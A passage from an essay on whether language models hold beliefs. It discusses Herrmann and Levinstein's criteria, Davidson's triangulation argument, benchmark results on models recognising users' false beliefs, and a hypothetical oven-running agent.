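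Use requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces text. Suppose a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella, and researchers then alter its activity so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model now recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using its original belief. Yang and Jia's retraction experiment is a test of this kind.

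Herrmann and Levinstein advise researchers to begin with true beliefs, whereas Davidson says that a creature must be able to show that it can believe falsely. These views conflict less than they seem to, because Davidson's principle of charity also has an interpreter assume that a stranger is mostly right before she looks for his mistakes. Herrmann and Levinstein cite this principle in support of their advice, and they hope to detect systematically false beliefs once they can reliably find true ones.

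False beliefs can also help identify what a probe detects. Well-established facts are true, easy to check online and accepted by most people in the West, so a probe tested only on them could be detecting any of these properties. Hardly anyone besides the cake model thinks that cakes bake at 450°F, so a probe that detects common opinion should mark the statement as false, while one that detects the model's own belief should mark it as true.

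The two approaches disagree about what a false belief involves. Another researcher, Harding, had proposed that a representation must be capable of being wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein consider this requirement redundant for their purposes, since anything that represents truth could assign the wrong value to a claim. This is the weak reading of "believe falsely". Their four standards don't require a model to have any idea that its beliefs could be false, though a model that met all four could also have that idea.

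### When the user is wrong

One way to look for the concept of false belief in models is to see how they handle other people's mistakes. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur et al., 2024) does this with 13,000 questions about facts, beliefs and knowledge. In one task, a user says "I believe that", followed by a true or false statement, and then asks whether she believes it. The correct answer is always yes, even when the statement is false.

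The version published in November 2025, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, tested 24 models. GPT-4o answered correctly 98.2 per cent of the time when the user's belief was true and 64.4 per cent when it was false. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from more than 90 per cent to 14.4 per cent. Their wrong answers seem to imply that the user doesn't believe what she has just said she believes.

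The results suggest that these models have some grasp of false belief. In the 2024 version, models scored 80.7 per cent on a third person's beliefs but 54.4 per cent on the user's own false beliefs. If they couldn't understand that someone might believe a falsehood, we would expect them to fail in both cases. When the user is wrong, they may be correcting the statement rather than answering the question. Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify users' erroneous beliefs* reports that the newest models in the published study could tell true statements from false ones more than 90 per cent of the time, so they were well able to notice the user's mistake.

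*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (August 2026) later repeated the task on ten models with 500 true and 500 false statements, replacing "believe" with expressions such as "suppose", "am certain" and "was told". Depending on the expression, accuracy ranged from 50 points higher on true statements to 14 points higher on false ones. The weakness therefore persists, but a score for one verb is weak evidence of whether a model understands belief in general.

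In a story about someone who may or may not know where an object is, the verb "thinks" suggests that she is wrong. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), a study of 41 models with publicly available weights, found that "thinks" made both people and models more likely to attribute a mistaken belief to her. The effect was stronger in larger models. A model could pass some false-belief tasks by picking up this cue, so success is also weaker evidence of understanding than it seems.

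Even a model that failed every such task might have beliefs of its own, since three-year-olds have beliefs even though they misjudge where Sally will look. Suzgun's results give mixed evidence on whether models meet the strong reading's requirement, a grasp of what it is to be wrong.

### Whether models believe anything

Some philosophers and computer scientists think that no result of this kind could show that a language model has beliefs. Murray Shanahan, whom Herrmann and Levinstein quote, argued in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because, at a fundamental level, it only predicts sequences of words.

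Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to achieve with how it achieves it. Evolution selects for leaving descendants, not for having true beliefs, yet people often track the truth because doing so helped their ancestors survive. Similarly, keeping track of which statements are true could help a model predict text. Their reply answers Shanahan's argument but doesn't show that models have beliefs. They leave open whether any model has a representation that meets their standards, and say that it wouldn't be very useful to attribute beliefs to a model without one.

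Davidson wouldn't rely on Shanahan's argument either, since he denies that knowing a machine's program tells us whether it thinks. His objection is about the connection between words and things. In *Dil, Düşünce ve Turing*, an article in Turkish on Davidson and machine intelligence, Akoğlan (2024) applies it to language models, which learn only from language and have no body through which to experience the things that words describe. When someone exchanges messages with a model, there is no shared object that both can react to, so there is no triangle of the kind Davidson thinks an interpreter needs. Akoğlan concludes that we can't tell whether models think, and that we still couldn't tell if everyone agreed that they had passed Turing's test.

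Others think that words can refer to things without this kind of contact. Herrmann and Levinstein mention two lines of defence, including Mandelkern and Linzen's argument that models can refer to things because reference depends partly on connections outside the speaker. Davidson accepts something similar for people's use of the word "squid". A defender could say that models are connected to squid through the people who wrote their training text. Davidson could answer that a person who has never encountered a squid has encountered many other things, whereas a model trained only on text has encountered none.

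Piantadosi and Hill instead emphasize the roles concepts play within a system. On this view, a model could have a concept of cake because of how it connects cakes with ovens, flour and birthdays. The cake model somewhat supports this defence, since changing one statement changed what the model wrote about many related things. But Davidson denied that a program's links between "dog" and thousands of other words would give the word a meaning. The experiments show that the links in today's models are far richer and more useful than a list, but not whether any number of links could substitute for contact with dogs.

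### An agent in charge of an oven

Herrmann and Levinstein wrote in 2024 that language models don't plan far ahead and have no bodies with which to act on the world. That description fits chatbots better than agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with software tools, cameras or machines. Akoğlan suggests that a robot with senses, or a model that combines language with vision and other abilities, might meet Davidson's condition.

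Suppose the cake model runs a real bakery oven. It sets the temperature to 450°F, and a camera shows it that the cakes are burnt outside and raw in the middle. The baker sees the same cakes and complains. The model and the baker are now reacting to the same object and to each other, as the two people with the lion did, and the model's false statement has consequences that don't depend on what anybody wrote. If the model then lowers the temperature, it does something the middle reading requires.

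Having tools doesn't automatically put an agent in causal contact with the things it writes about. An agent that reads a customer's complaint receives more text, and an agent that books a flight may deal only with a website. A thermometer reading is also just a number, but it is caused by the oven's heat, not by someone's description of the heat. How far an agent meets Davidson's conditions will depend on which of its words are connected to things in this way. It might have enough experience of ovens to mean something by "oven" while everything it writes about squid still comes from other people's sentences.

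The oven would also allow a better test of belief than a conversation. The experimenter could give the agent a thermometer that reads too high. If the agent checked a second thermometer, compared both with the state of the cakes and stopped trusting the first, it would be correcting a source of error as well as the oven's temperature. The experimenter would have to use faults described in neither the training text nor the agent's instructions, because otherwise the agent might only be following a procedure for dealing with bad thermometers.

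Herrmann and Levinstein note that a standard model starts every conversation in the same state, with no memory of earlier ones. An agent that corrected the oven temperature on Monday could therefore set it to 450°F again on Tuesday, unless it kept a note and read it. An agent that reads "I thought cakes needed 450°F, but they burned" can compare what it believed with what it found, as the man with the empty pocket did. The experimenter could test whether the agent treats the note as a record of its own mistake, or just as an instruction to use a lower temperature, by seeing whether it also rechecks the biscuits and bread for which it relied on the same false information.
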